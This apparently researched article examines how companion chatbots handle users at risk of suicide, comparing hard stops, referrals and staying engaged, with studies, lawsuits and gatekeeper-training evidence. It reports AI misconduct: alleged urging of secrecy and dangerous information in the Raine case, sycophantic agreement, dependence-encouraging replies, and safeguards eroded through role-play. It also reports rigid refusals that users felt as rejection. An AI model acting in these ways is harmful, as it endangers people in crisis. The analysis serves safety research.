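# Crisis handling in companion chatbots: staying engaged, offering a crisis line and noticing implied suicide risk

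## Companion chatbots, suicidal crisis and the parts of a crisis protocol

A companion chatbot is an AI system built to meet a user's social needs through a relationship that lasts over many conversations. The user usually talks to a persona, a character with a name, a manner and a history shared with that user. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. An analysis for the California Legislature distinguishes them from general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini by their explicit marketing as companions.

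The boundary between companion chatbots and general assistants is blurry in practice. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give adaptive, human-like replies, meet social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. A general assistant that remembers its user could well meet this definition. Much of the published data on suicidal crisis also comes from general assistants, so applying it to companions requires some caution.

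Some users tell companion chatbots that they want to die. A crisis protocol is the rules and mechanisms a product uses to detect and respond to signs of suicide risk. California already requires operators of companion chatbots to have one, but there is much less agreement on what a good one contains.

### Where a protocol can act

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, sorts possible interventions into model, product and policy. Dividing them further, into six layers, is more useful for companion chatbots because a persona and a long memory each create distinct problems.

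The trained model writes the chatbot's replies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that match human preferences and the company's own idea of how Claude should behave. In late 2025 Anthropic tested its models on suicide and self-harm without the product's standing instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios that ran over several turns. The lower figure is more relevant to companion chatbots because companion relationships consist almost entirely of long conversations.

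Persona instructions are written directions that the model receives before the conversation begins. In a companion product, they describe the character the model plays, and they can also tell it what to do if the user mentions suicide. If they don't, the model has only its training to guide it while it plays the character.

Past suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of later suicide, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, and most AI systems have no access to that history. A companion that remembers earlier conversations would have some of it if the user had disclosed it. Memory can also do harm by sustaining delusions across conversations or deepening a user's dependence.

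A risk classifier is a separate model, often a small one, that scans the conversation for signs of danger. Products differ in what they do when the classifier detects risk. According to CHAI's *Safety Center*, the companion app scans every user message in real time and, after a detection, either refuses to generate a reply or substitutes a safer one. Anthropic's classifier brings up a banner with crisis services, and Anthropic trains Claude to remain supportive in the conversation. Fiction that centres on suicide also triggers the banner.

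The screen covers everything the user sees apart from the character's words. Replika has described a "Get Help" button above the text field that opens a crisis screen with a US hotline number. The button helps only users who decide to press it. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which covers the company's chatbot Pi, allows for a pause in the conversation as well as a referral. A hard stop is a fixed crisis message that replaces or ends the conversation.

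Human review is the last and most expensive layer. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reported that OpenAI routes some dangerous conversations to human reviewers. But review may not lead to any contact with the user. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support.

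*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested direct outreach by clinicians to users of Sona, a mental-health chatbot rather than a companion. In the first phase, 81 of 624 adults reported on a screening questionnaire that they had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Clinicians began outreach an average of 11 minutes after the alert and reached 25 of the 81. The second phase added text messages alongside phone calls, and a classifier that checked each transcript after the conversation ended. Clinicians reached 73 of the 172 people who set off an alert. In both phases, more than half of those flagged never had contact with a clinician, even though participants knew that one might call. The clinicians worked only on weekdays, and the study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the calls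 improved anyone's safety.

### Levels of suicidal thinking

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. Clinicians commonly grade it with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which gives different professions a shared vocabulary. The lowest level is passive ideation, in which the person wishes to be dead but does not think of killing themselves. Active ideation includes thoughts of killing oneself. In more severe ideation, the person has some intention of acting on these thoughts, and at the most severe level they also have a specific plan. The scale also records behaviour, such as preparations and past attempts. Self-harm without any wish to die is distinct from suicidal ideation, though the two often occur in the same people.

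Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move along this scale toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation. A level that was right at the start of a chat may be wrong an hour later.

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* describes every assessment of suicide risk as a weak predictor of who will act. Saltz and Leibowicz quote a rough estimate from Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. As a forecast of death, a "high risk" label is therefore wrong about 96 times in a hundred. The opposite error is worse, since a person labelled "low risk" may soon act on thoughts they never voiced. Because of these errors, some in the field question whether anyone should assign risk levels at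 all.

A chatbot can still use the levels to help decide what to ask next and how urgently to involve another person, but they do not justify treating a user as safe for the rest of the conversation.

### What happens when someone contacts a crisis line

A crisis line is a telephone, text or chat service where trained people help someone in crisis. The main one in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people can call, text or reach by online chat. According to the California Department of Public Health, it is open to anyone in a suicidal, mental health or substance use crisis and to people worried about someone else. Depending on the service, the person who answers may be a counsellor, a volunteer or someone who has been through a crisis themselves.

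Crisis lines often follow a sequence called question, persuade, refer, which is also the basis of training for gatekeepers (laypeople who learn to recognise suicide risk). The responder asks whether the caller is thinking of self-harm and has a plan, encourages them to accept help, and directs them to it. If the responder judges the danger to be imminent, they may call emergency services, which is known as active rescue. People with lived experience told Saltz and Leibowicz that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear this could lead to an involuntary psychiatric hold. Members of minority groups at higher risk of police violence have another reason to be wary.

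A referral is any suggestion that the user contact a person or service outside the chat. A banner with a phone number is about the most minimal form. In a warm handoff, the helper connects the person directly to the next source of help and stays until they are in contact. It is an open question whether a chatbot can do this.

### How many people bring suicidal thoughts to chatbots

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society equated this to 1.2 million people a week. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate had not changed, roughly 1.35 million people a week would have been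 having such conversations.

The 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs at the upper end of the Columbia scale. It omits people with passive ideation and people whose risk is implied by hints, euphemism, circumstances or a pattern over time. A second figure from OpenAI includes implicit indicators, but it is a share of all messages, about 0.05%, instead of a share of people. The company warns that both estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, and that its detection system produces some false positives.

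Newer research shows how much such numbers depend on definitions. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public dataset. The share was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which an identifiable real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, and 4.90%, about 23 times as high, when they counted every conversation that touched on mental health. Neither figure measures suicidal thoughts, so neither can update OpenAI's estimate. They recommend reporting crisis conversations separately from clinical help-seeking and general emotional talk, which would make future figures easier to compare.

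The rarity of suicide risk also makes it hard to detect. The classifier that McBain and colleagues used caught 87% of the mental-health conversations in a validation sample and correctly excluded about 95% of the rest. If an equally accurate suicide-risk detector were applied to a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) were at risk, it would flag about 1,300 of them, along with some 50,000 people who were not at risk. Fewer than three flags in a hundred would be correct. A purpose-built detector may do much better, but any protocol still has to consider how a flag affects a user who was never in danger. An unneeded banner does that user far less harm than an unneeded hard stop.

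Counting only the suicidal thoughts that users volunteer probably understates how common they are. In the second phase of the Sona study, 133 of 650 participants (20.5%) screened positive for suicidal thoughts when asked directly in a questionnaire. Over the following 30 days, their conversations produced 50 alerts for suicidal ideation. Glasner and colleagues had recruited people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety for this phase, and the questionnaire item also picks up passive thoughts, so the 20.5% is a poor estimate for chatbot users in general. Still, the gap suggests that many people with suicidal thoughts will talk to a chatbot for weeks without mentioning them.

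Surveys suggest that many young people use chatbots privately for support. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that 19.2% of respondents had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told no one about it. The Jed Foundation (2026), a US nonprofit for youth suicide prevention, collected data from more than 5,500 middle and high school students and found that over one in ten talked to AI for companionship. Students who used AI for companionship or emotional support were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours. This correlation may simply mean that students who are already struggling turn to AI to talk.

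One study suggests otherwise. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026), 58 people with significant depression or anxiety said they would be less inclined to turn to a chatbot with suicidal thoughts than to friends, family or professionals. The sample was small, and stated intentions are a weak guide to what people do late at night when nobody else is awake.

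None of these figures comes from a companion app. Better data may be available after July 2027, when operators in California must start reporting how many crisis referrals they issue each year.

### The five steps of a protocol, and where people disagree

A complete protocol has five steps. They may repeat several times in one conversation, because the user's level of risk can change.

1. Notice. The model or the classifier picks up a sign that the user may be at risk, whether stated or implied.
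2. Ask. The chatbot asks directly whether the user is thinking about suicide and, if so, about intent and plans. Sona had instructions to do this when several indirect warning signs appeared together. The published protocols of CHAI and Inflection AI mention no such question and go straight from detection to a response.
3. Respond. The chatbot acknowledges what the user has said and withholds anything that could encourage or facilitate self-harm.
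4. Refer. The product offers a crisis line, a professional or a trusted person, through the chatbot's reply, through the screen or both.
5. Follow up. The chatbot continues to support the user after the referral, finds out whether they made contact, and returns to the subject later. This can include help with a safety plan, a short personal document that lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to call.

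Major AI developers mostly agree on providing crisis resources to a user who speaks openly of suicide. Three other requirements for companion chatbots are in dispute: noticing implied risk, offering a crisis line without using the offer to end the conversation, and continuing to support the user after the offer, even if they decline it.

Those who favour referring and limiting think a companion is not competent to manage a crisis and should move the user to human help quickly. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* takes a similar position, calling for a warm handoff to crisis services when a user is in acute distress. Those who favour staying and connecting reply that cutting off a person in crisis can itself do harm, so the chatbot should keep talking while it helps the user reach other people. Those who would have the companion stay in character argue that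 the user chose to confide in that persona, and that a sudden switch to an official voice may feel like rejection in the middle of a crisis.

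## The case for referring the user and limiting the conversation

People who favour referring the user and limiting the conversation point out that a companion chatbot can't examine anyone, consult a colleague or visit the user, and that a mistake in a suicidal crisis may be irreversible. The simplest way to limit the chatbot's role is a hard stop.

Unlike a reply that the model composes on the spot, a hard stop uses wording that clinicians can approve in advance and that stays the same however long the user has known the companion. The approach has a precedent in search engines, which, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, have shown crisis numbers for over a decade. But a companion's user may have months of shared history with the persona, unlike someone making a single search.

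### Safeguards in long conversations

The best-known evidence for limiting conversations is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when a user mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happens. In Anthropic's tests, Claude scored lower on longer scenarios than on single messages, which is consistent with OpenAI's account, but the two tests used different material, so the gap doesn't measure decline within a conversation.

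Users can also gradually get a model to break its safety rules, for instance by presenting a dangerous question as research or role-play, as Saltz and Leibowicz describe. Companion chatbots are especially vulnerable to this because people normally use them for role-play.

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the problem in *The Slow Drift of Support*. They used GPT-5.2 to create 50 fictional patients, each with a background, a psychological vulnerability and a plan for slowly raising the pressure. GPT-5.2 then played the patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3, and judged each reply against criteria set in advance. A conversation stopped at the first breach. When the patients followed a fixed plan, 87.3% of conversations ended in a breach, after 9.21 turns on average. When they adapted to each reply and probed for weaknesses,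 88% did, but after 4.64 turns on average.

Most of these breaches were much milder than encouraging suicide, and few endorsed self-harm. About half expressed false certainty, such as telling the patient they would definitely be fine. Another 20.5% involved taking on a professional's role, and 12.1% involved language that encouraged dependence or exclusivity. Some companion personas would probably fail the dependence criterion by design, because they are sold partly as the user's special confidant.

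It is also unclear whether the models' safeguards decayed. A model with a constant 10% chance of a breach in each reply would fail in about 88% of 20-turn conversations without any decay. The fixed plans also became more demanding over time, which could explain later failures without any change in the model. Clearing the conversation and starting afresh should help if safeguards decay, but not if the risk is the same at every turn. In that case, the developer has to improve the replies or reduce their number.

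Cheng and colleagues recommend that a chatbot that detects high risk should de-escalate, change the subject and quickly provide human support or a hotline, instead of continuing to chat or trying to persuade the user. Their experiment didn't compare those responses with a continued conversation, so this recommendation is a clinical judgement.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% when GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, received summaries of earlier safety-relevant context. This is a relative improvement, so it doesn't show how often the model still fails, but it suggests that weak safeguards in long conversations are partly an engineering problem. The case for limiting conversations weakens as developers solve that problem.

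### Agreement, secrecy and accountability

Even a chatbot that never gives dangerous information can make a suicidal person worse by agreeing with them. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, and this leads to a habit of flattery and agreement known as sycophancy. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast this with skilled clinicians, who acknowledge a patient's pain but gently question the conclusions they draw from it. A companion that only acknowledges the pain may confirm the user's belief that nothing can improve.

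An agreeable companion is most dangerous during acute suicidal thinking, when the user is least able to disagree with it. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. She describes acute suicidal thinking as tunnel vision, in which people find it hard to remember past resilience or imagine a different future. They may not realise that the intensity is likely to pass within days or even hours.

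A companion chatbot can also become the only one a user tells about suicidal thoughts. The Jed Foundation cites a 2025 Common Sense Media report in which a third of teenage users of AI companions had chosen to discuss something important with the AI instead of a person. The fear is that users who confide in a chatbot will feel enough relief to put off telling anyone who could intervene.

The death by suicide of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, in February 2025 illustrates this fear. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry while hiding the severity of her distress from her parents, best friend and human therapist. ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted the service. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter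 from opening up to others.

Nobody can know whether Rottenberg would have told someone if Harry had not existed. People hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists long before chatbots. Her case is better evidence that a referral alone can be too little, since a hard stop would have given her a number she already had. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that a person with suicidal intent needs to be connected to a human trained to assess suicide risk.

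The last argument concerns accountability. Clinicians accept a duty of care, and the law sets enforceable limits on when and how they must act, including when to involve emergency services. Nobody assumes that duty when a user confides in a companion chatbot. Whiteside objects that chatbots can sound therapeutic without the substance or accountability of real psychological care. This is a good reason to bring in a human, but a hard stop doesn't guarantee that one will be involved. If the user ignores the message, the company has followed its own rule, but no clinician is responsible for the user.

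### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025, and they sued OpenAI over his death that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him dangerous information and urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family. OpenAI disputes their claims.

The Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to give users a space to feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". The new instruction also told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm, which the family considers incompatible with never quitting the conversation. They say that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI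 Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their further allegation that OpenAI uses blocking technology on requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company's filing, he told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The filing also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argues he violated its terms of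 use and deliberately worked around the safety filters.

Much of both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can refer someone to help a hundred times and still give harmful replies in between. If OpenAI's count is right, repeated referrals were not enough to keep Adam safe, which supports those who want limits as well as referrals. But this doesn't show that ending the conversation would have saved him. The complaint alleges several failures, and a chatbot could avoid giving dangerous information or encouraging secrecy without cutting the user off.

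The case is still in progress. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine suit among those in the petition. By December there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a central dispute in which OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which would shield it from product liability law, while the families call its design choices product defects. The Lebanese family's suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after their 15-year-old son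 expressed suicidal thoughts.

### Who supports which limits

Google has one of the stricter company policies for Gemini, a general assistant. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared company policies in February 2026, Gemini redirected users to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation if a prompt was very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. CHAI's companion app can also refuse to generate a reply.

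The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* also treats disengagement as a safety measure. The organisation, which advised the Raines' lawyers, criticises ChatGPT for continuing the conversation while self-harm flags on Adam's account increased tenfold.

The Jed Foundation wants strict limits but opposes abandoning the user. In an open letter, it calls on companies to keep safeguards from weakening over long sessions, and to reset or pause the system in high-risk contexts and late at night. It also wants a warm handoff to crisis services, help with safety planning during the conversation, and a supportive message 24 to 72 hours later. The foundation criticises platforms for responding to young people who show warning signs by "abandoning or shutting them out", so its letter does not support ending the conversation without offering further help.

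The foundation's most far-reaching demand is that no company offer an emotionally responsive chatbot to anyone under 18. It says these products lead users to put off seeking help and create false intimacy. It rejects self-reported birthdays as proof of age. For adults, it would allow simulated relationships only for practising specific skills, such as communication, and never as friendship, romance or therapy. This restriction would probably rule out companion chatbots in their present form.

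Character.AI partly adopted this approach in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18. An age limit keeps minors from forming a relationship that would have to be interrupted in a crisis. But it depends on reliable age checks, which Saltz and Leibowicz say remain technically difficult, and it leaves adults unprotected. An age limit on companion apps would not have applied to either of the two deaths described above, because Rottenberg was 29 and Adam Raine used a general assistant.

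### Refusing information, suspending the persona and ending the conversation

A hard stop usually does three things at once, and the arguments for limiting a conversation do not support all three equally.

* Refusing dangerous information means withholding anything that would help the user harm themselves. The conversation can continue.
* Suspending the persona means that the chatbot stops speaking as the character, or drops the parts of the character that claim friendship, love or clinical skill.
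* Ending the conversation means that the product stops generating replies, either for a while or permanently.

The case for refusing to give dangerous information is very strong. Whiteside counts reducing access to lethal means among the most effective strategies in suicide prevention, and wants chatbots to block requests about methods every time. The Jed Foundation extends the rule to role-play and hypothetical questions, which is particularly relevant to companion chatbots. An earlier study by McBain and colleagues suggests that refusal is feasible, at least for blunt requests. They put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, and Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbots regularly refused the six riskiest. Responses varied more when a high-risk question was slightly indirect.

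The evidence on long conversations suggests that developers should not rely on the conversational model alone for this refusal. A separate classifier can check each reply before the user sees it, however long the conversation has lasted. OpenAI already does this, though it acknowledged in 2025 that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of harmful content and let it through.

A persona's tendency to agree with the user and its promises of secrecy are better reasons for changing it. Whiteside points out that people share scripts online for building an AI therapist, including instructions never to refer the user to professionals. She wants the chatbot to decline that role, say that it is a machine and help the user work out whom to talk to. A persona that promises secrecy or claims to be the only one who understands the user should also lose those traits in a crisis. These objections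 apply to what the character claims and encourages, and don't show that its name or familiar tone is harmful.

Ending the conversation has the weakest support. Only the argument about long conversations applies to it directly, and that argument favours limiting length more than ending the conversation when the user discloses suicidal intent. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT responds correctly when the user first mentions suicidal intent but fails many messages later. Ending the conversation at the first mention would therefore stop it while the safeguards were working. This objection is weaker for companion chatbots, because users may first disclose suicidal intent after months of conversation.

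Ending the conversation may also fail to keep the user away from chatbots, because the user can open a new chat or another app, possibly one with worse safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make protections hold across conversations, so that a user who expressed suicidal intent in one chat would get an appropriate response in the next.

### The objection that a hard stop abandons the user

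A person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may experience a fixed message as rejection. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off the conversation may itself be a harm if the AI system could have helped. They quote McBain and colleagues (2025), who accept that referrals to a crisis line may help but consider hard stops a possible "missed opportunity", because they artificially restrict what the interaction could achieve. A chatbot that has ended the conversation can't ask about immediate danger or help the user decide whom to call.

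Defenders of the hard stop can reply that continuing the conversation is better only if the chatbot responds well. An interruption is predictable, but one of the next 50 replies might reinforce the user's reasons for dying. A companion that is always available may also remove the pressure to contact anyone else. On this view, a small harm to many users is justified if it prevents a catastrophic harm to a few.

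This reply is persuasive when a developer can't trust its model to hold a safe conversation. Even then, it relies on the user accepting the referral. One of the unsolved problems Partnership on AI lists for the field is that some users prefer talking to AI and don't want a handoff. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that for some of them, a chatbot may be the only help available at that moment. A hard stop also shuts out every user whom the classifier flags by mistake.

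A better defence is to change what the chatbot says when it stops. This wording already varies widely between products. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce two replies to a request for dangerous information. One is a two-sentence refusal with a link to a suicide-prevention organisation. The other acknowledges the user's pain, lists several crisis lines and suggests the kinds of people the user might approach. Both withhold the information, but only the second does much to help the user decide what to do next.

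Whiteside thinks that in an acute crisis, the chatbot should focus on getting the user through the next ten minutes, offer to connect them to 988 and share steps for lowering distress while they are on the line. The more distressed the user, the more firmly the chatbot should direct them towards another person. She also wants chatbots to strictly block language that encourages harm or romanticises suicide, which they can do without ending the conversation.

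## The case for staying in the conversation and connecting the user to people

A chatbot can keep talking to a suicidal user without trying to treat them. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbots act as community helpers, also called gatekeepers. These are laypeople, such as teachers, religious leaders and peers, who both calm a person in crisis and connect them to suitable help, but don't provide therapy.

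Kaveladze and colleagues think some developers make chatbots avoid crisis conversations mainly to limit their own liability. They share the worry that this harms users who have nowhere else to turn, and add that it may discourage people from seeking help again. For example, a teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a stock helpline message may conclude that opening up was a mistake. This is plausible, but the article contains no new data.

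Several authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Seven of the 14 work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, and Microsoft Research supported the article. Two others work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide-prevention skills. The article suggests that governments might protect developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines for crisis support, which could benefit Microsoft. These interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

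### Six principles for a chatbot

Kaveladze and colleagues take six principles from community helpers and apply them to chatbots.

* Investigate warning signs. After detecting signs of a crisis, the chatbot asks the user directly about their level of risk and responds in proportion.
* Engage and connect. The chatbot stays supportive before and during a referral, without encouraging the user to rely on it too heavily.
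* Facilitate referral. The chatbot and the user look for help that the user could realistically use and would find culturally familiar, such as a local peer-support group, online counselling or housing assistance. They then work out the next steps together.
* Provide initial support. If the user is open to it, the chatbot helps them write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line.
* Reduce stigma. The chatbot talks openly about mental health and directs the user towards safety without refusing difficult topics.
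* Acknowledge limitations. The chatbot explains what it can't do and how it handles private information, and says that trained people are a more reliable choice.

Most of this is compatible with refusing to give dangerous information, which is the best-supported limit the other side proposes. Kaveladze and colleagues want the chatbot to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects. Their proposal covers adults and older adolescents, and they accept that younger children need stricter safeguards.

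The hardest principle for a companion chatbot to follow is to engage users without encouraging over-reliance, because the product depends on users becoming attached to it. Kaveladze and colleagues also do not settle how a playful persona should behave in a crisis.

### The human model

The best-known gatekeeper course is Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), which teaches three steps that crisis lines often follow. The psychologist Paul Quinnett introduced it in 1995, and its basic version takes about an hour and a half.

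Mental Health First Aid, which began in Australia in 2000, covers mental health problems more broadly. Its steps are to assess the risk of suicide or harm, listen without judgement, give reassurance and information, encourage professional help, and encourage self-help and other support. The program is closer to what Kaveladze and colleagues have in mind, because listening and informal support are steps in their own right.

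Under their proposal, a chatbot would still have to do more than a layperson does under QPR. Hawgood, Woodward and colleagues (2021), in *Gatekeeper Training and Minimum Standards of Competency*, say that community gatekeepers should focus on identifying and referring people, and leave risk assessment and treatment to professionals. Helping someone write a safety plan goes beyond that. A chatbot that offers this help would need to be tested separately on it, because evidence about QPR doesn't cover it.

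Kaveladze and colleagues also draw on an older idea of gatekeeping, quoting a 1971 paper by Snyder. Snyder opposed "formal referral as a standard operating procedure" and wanted helpers to find the routes to help that troubled people already use in their community. For a chatbot user, that might mean turning to a sister or a former teacher instead of a service they have never contacted.

### What trials of gatekeeper training show

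Researchers have mostly tested gatekeeper training in schools. *How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention?* (Wyman, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of QPR that began in 2004 in Cobb County, Georgia. The researchers randomly assigned 32 schools to train their staff immediately or later, and followed a sample of 342 staff.

After a year, training had greatly increased staff's confidence in the role, with an effect size of 1.22 (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). The effect was 0.46 on knowledge of warning signs and QPR behaviours, but only 0.23 on asking students about suicide. More than three-quarters of staff did not ask any student about suicide during the study. The benefit was concentrated among staff who were already asking students about suicide or distress before the training.

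Wyman and colleagues had set out two theories of how gatekeeping works. The surveillance theory holds that adults who know the warning signs will spot more students at risk, so a school should train as many staff as possible. The engagement theory holds that many suicidal students show no specific signs, and that training helps mainly the adults these students already talk to. The results fit the engagement theory better. Asking students about distress and having students come to them for help predicted which staff later made referrals, but gains in knowledge and attitudes did not.

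This is encouraging for companion chatbots, whose users already talk to them about their feelings. A trained teacher may still avoid asking about suicide out of fear or embarrassment, but a developer can instruct a chatbot to ask. A chatbot might therefore do better than people at asking the question, which is the step where gatekeeper training has had the least effect.

Other studies of staff behaviour have mixed results. *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program Encompassing Both Student and Teacher Training* (Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder, 2022) found that trained staff in German secondary schools had more conversations with students in need. But a study of QPR included in *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* found no significant increase in how often staff intervened with suicidal students.

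The evidence on suicide itself is much weaker. Wyman and colleagues did not design their trial to measure it, and very few trials could, because even a county with tens of thousands of adolescents has only a few youth suicides a year. Hawgood and colleagues call the evidence on suicide rates and suicidal behaviour "scant". Quinnett is one of the paper's authors, so this assessment doesn't come from opponents of the training. They also report that gains in knowledge and confidence last, though they decline somewhat, and that improvements in attitudes fade.

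One large trial, described in Wasserman and Hoven's *School-based suicide prevention programmes*, did measure suicidal behaviour. It covered 11,110 pupils at 168 schools in ten European Union countries, and some of the schools trained their staff in QPR. After a year, the staff training had made no significant difference to new suicide attempts or severe suicidal thoughts. A programme that taught pupils about mental health roughly halved both. According to the National Elf Service's *Suicide prevention in schools*, the control schools also displayed that programme's posters, which may have hidden some of the benefit of all the programmes. Only 41% of eligible pupils took part in the trial.

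Gatekeeping also depends on the services that gatekeepers refer people to. Quinnett (2023), in *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program*, acknowledges that these are often missing, understaffed or poorly trained in suicide risk. Likewise, even a chatbot that is excellent at persuading users to seek help may leave them on a waiting list.

The human precedent therefore gives a chatbot a sensible set of tasks, but it doesn't show that performing them prevents suicide.

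### What people in crisis say about chatbots

The closest evidence about users in crisis comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 53 written accounts from US adults who had turned to an AI system in a mental health crisis. They recruited these adults through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. They also interviewed 16 experts, including clinicians and advocates for particular communities.

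About a third of the respondents said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time. A third feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter didn't want to be a burden. Most had used ChatGPT. Venting was the most common activity (44%), and 19% asked for advice about their situation.

Afterwards, 60% took what Ajmani and colleagues call an evidence-based positive action: 22% used a coping skill that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. So about 38% contacted another person, which is the better measure if the aim is to connect users to people. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one.

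Ajmani and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of behaviour change in which people contemplate a change, prepare for it and then act. They think someone who confides in a chatbot is already contemplating help but may not be ready to call anyone. A referral skips the preparation. The proposed alternative is a "bridge conversation", in which the chatbot helps the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say. One advocate suggested that the chatbot and the user list the people in the user's life and consider who might be supportive.

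The study can't show that the chatbots caused any of these actions, because it had no comparison group and some respondents might have called a friend anyway. Ajmani and colleagues did not collect transcripts, so they relied on respondents' memories of the conversation each had chosen as most memorable. Nearly four in five were satisfied with that conversation. The results exclude anyone who died or became too unwell to answer a survey. Only four respondents described themselves as actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot.

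This also isn't independent support for the community-helper proposal, since all ten authors also co-wrote the article by Kaveladze and colleagues. They acknowledge that bridge conversations may be unsuitable when someone needs immediate escalation, and that developers would need clear rules for identifying those cases. Such conversations may also require a chatbot to collect and keep more sensitive information than a refusal would.

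An earlier study by a separate team, *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), found a similar mixture of gratitude and frustration. The team interviewed 19 people from eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. Most used Pi. Several described meaningful support in a crisis, and one said that talking to a chatbot had made it easier to start therapy with a human.

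The safety messages upset most participants. Li, 18, said being rejected after showing strong emotion felt like losing "your last chance to talk to people". Anna, 24, told her chatbot that she had already called a local crisis line and it hadn't helped. The chatbot kept sending her back to professionals while she asked it for some warmth. According to Siddals and colleagues, rejections like these were the closest thing to a harmful experience that any participant reported.

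The chatbots may still have been unsafe in other ways. The participants were volunteers, mostly well educated, with milder conditions. One of them, Richard, had tried chatbots more than 50 times and found they didn't help when his emotions were most intense. Anna also found them useless when she was too distressed to know what to ask for. These two accounts suggest that a protocol may fail if it relies on a suicidal user to lead the conversation.

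### How a refusal affects the rest of the conversation

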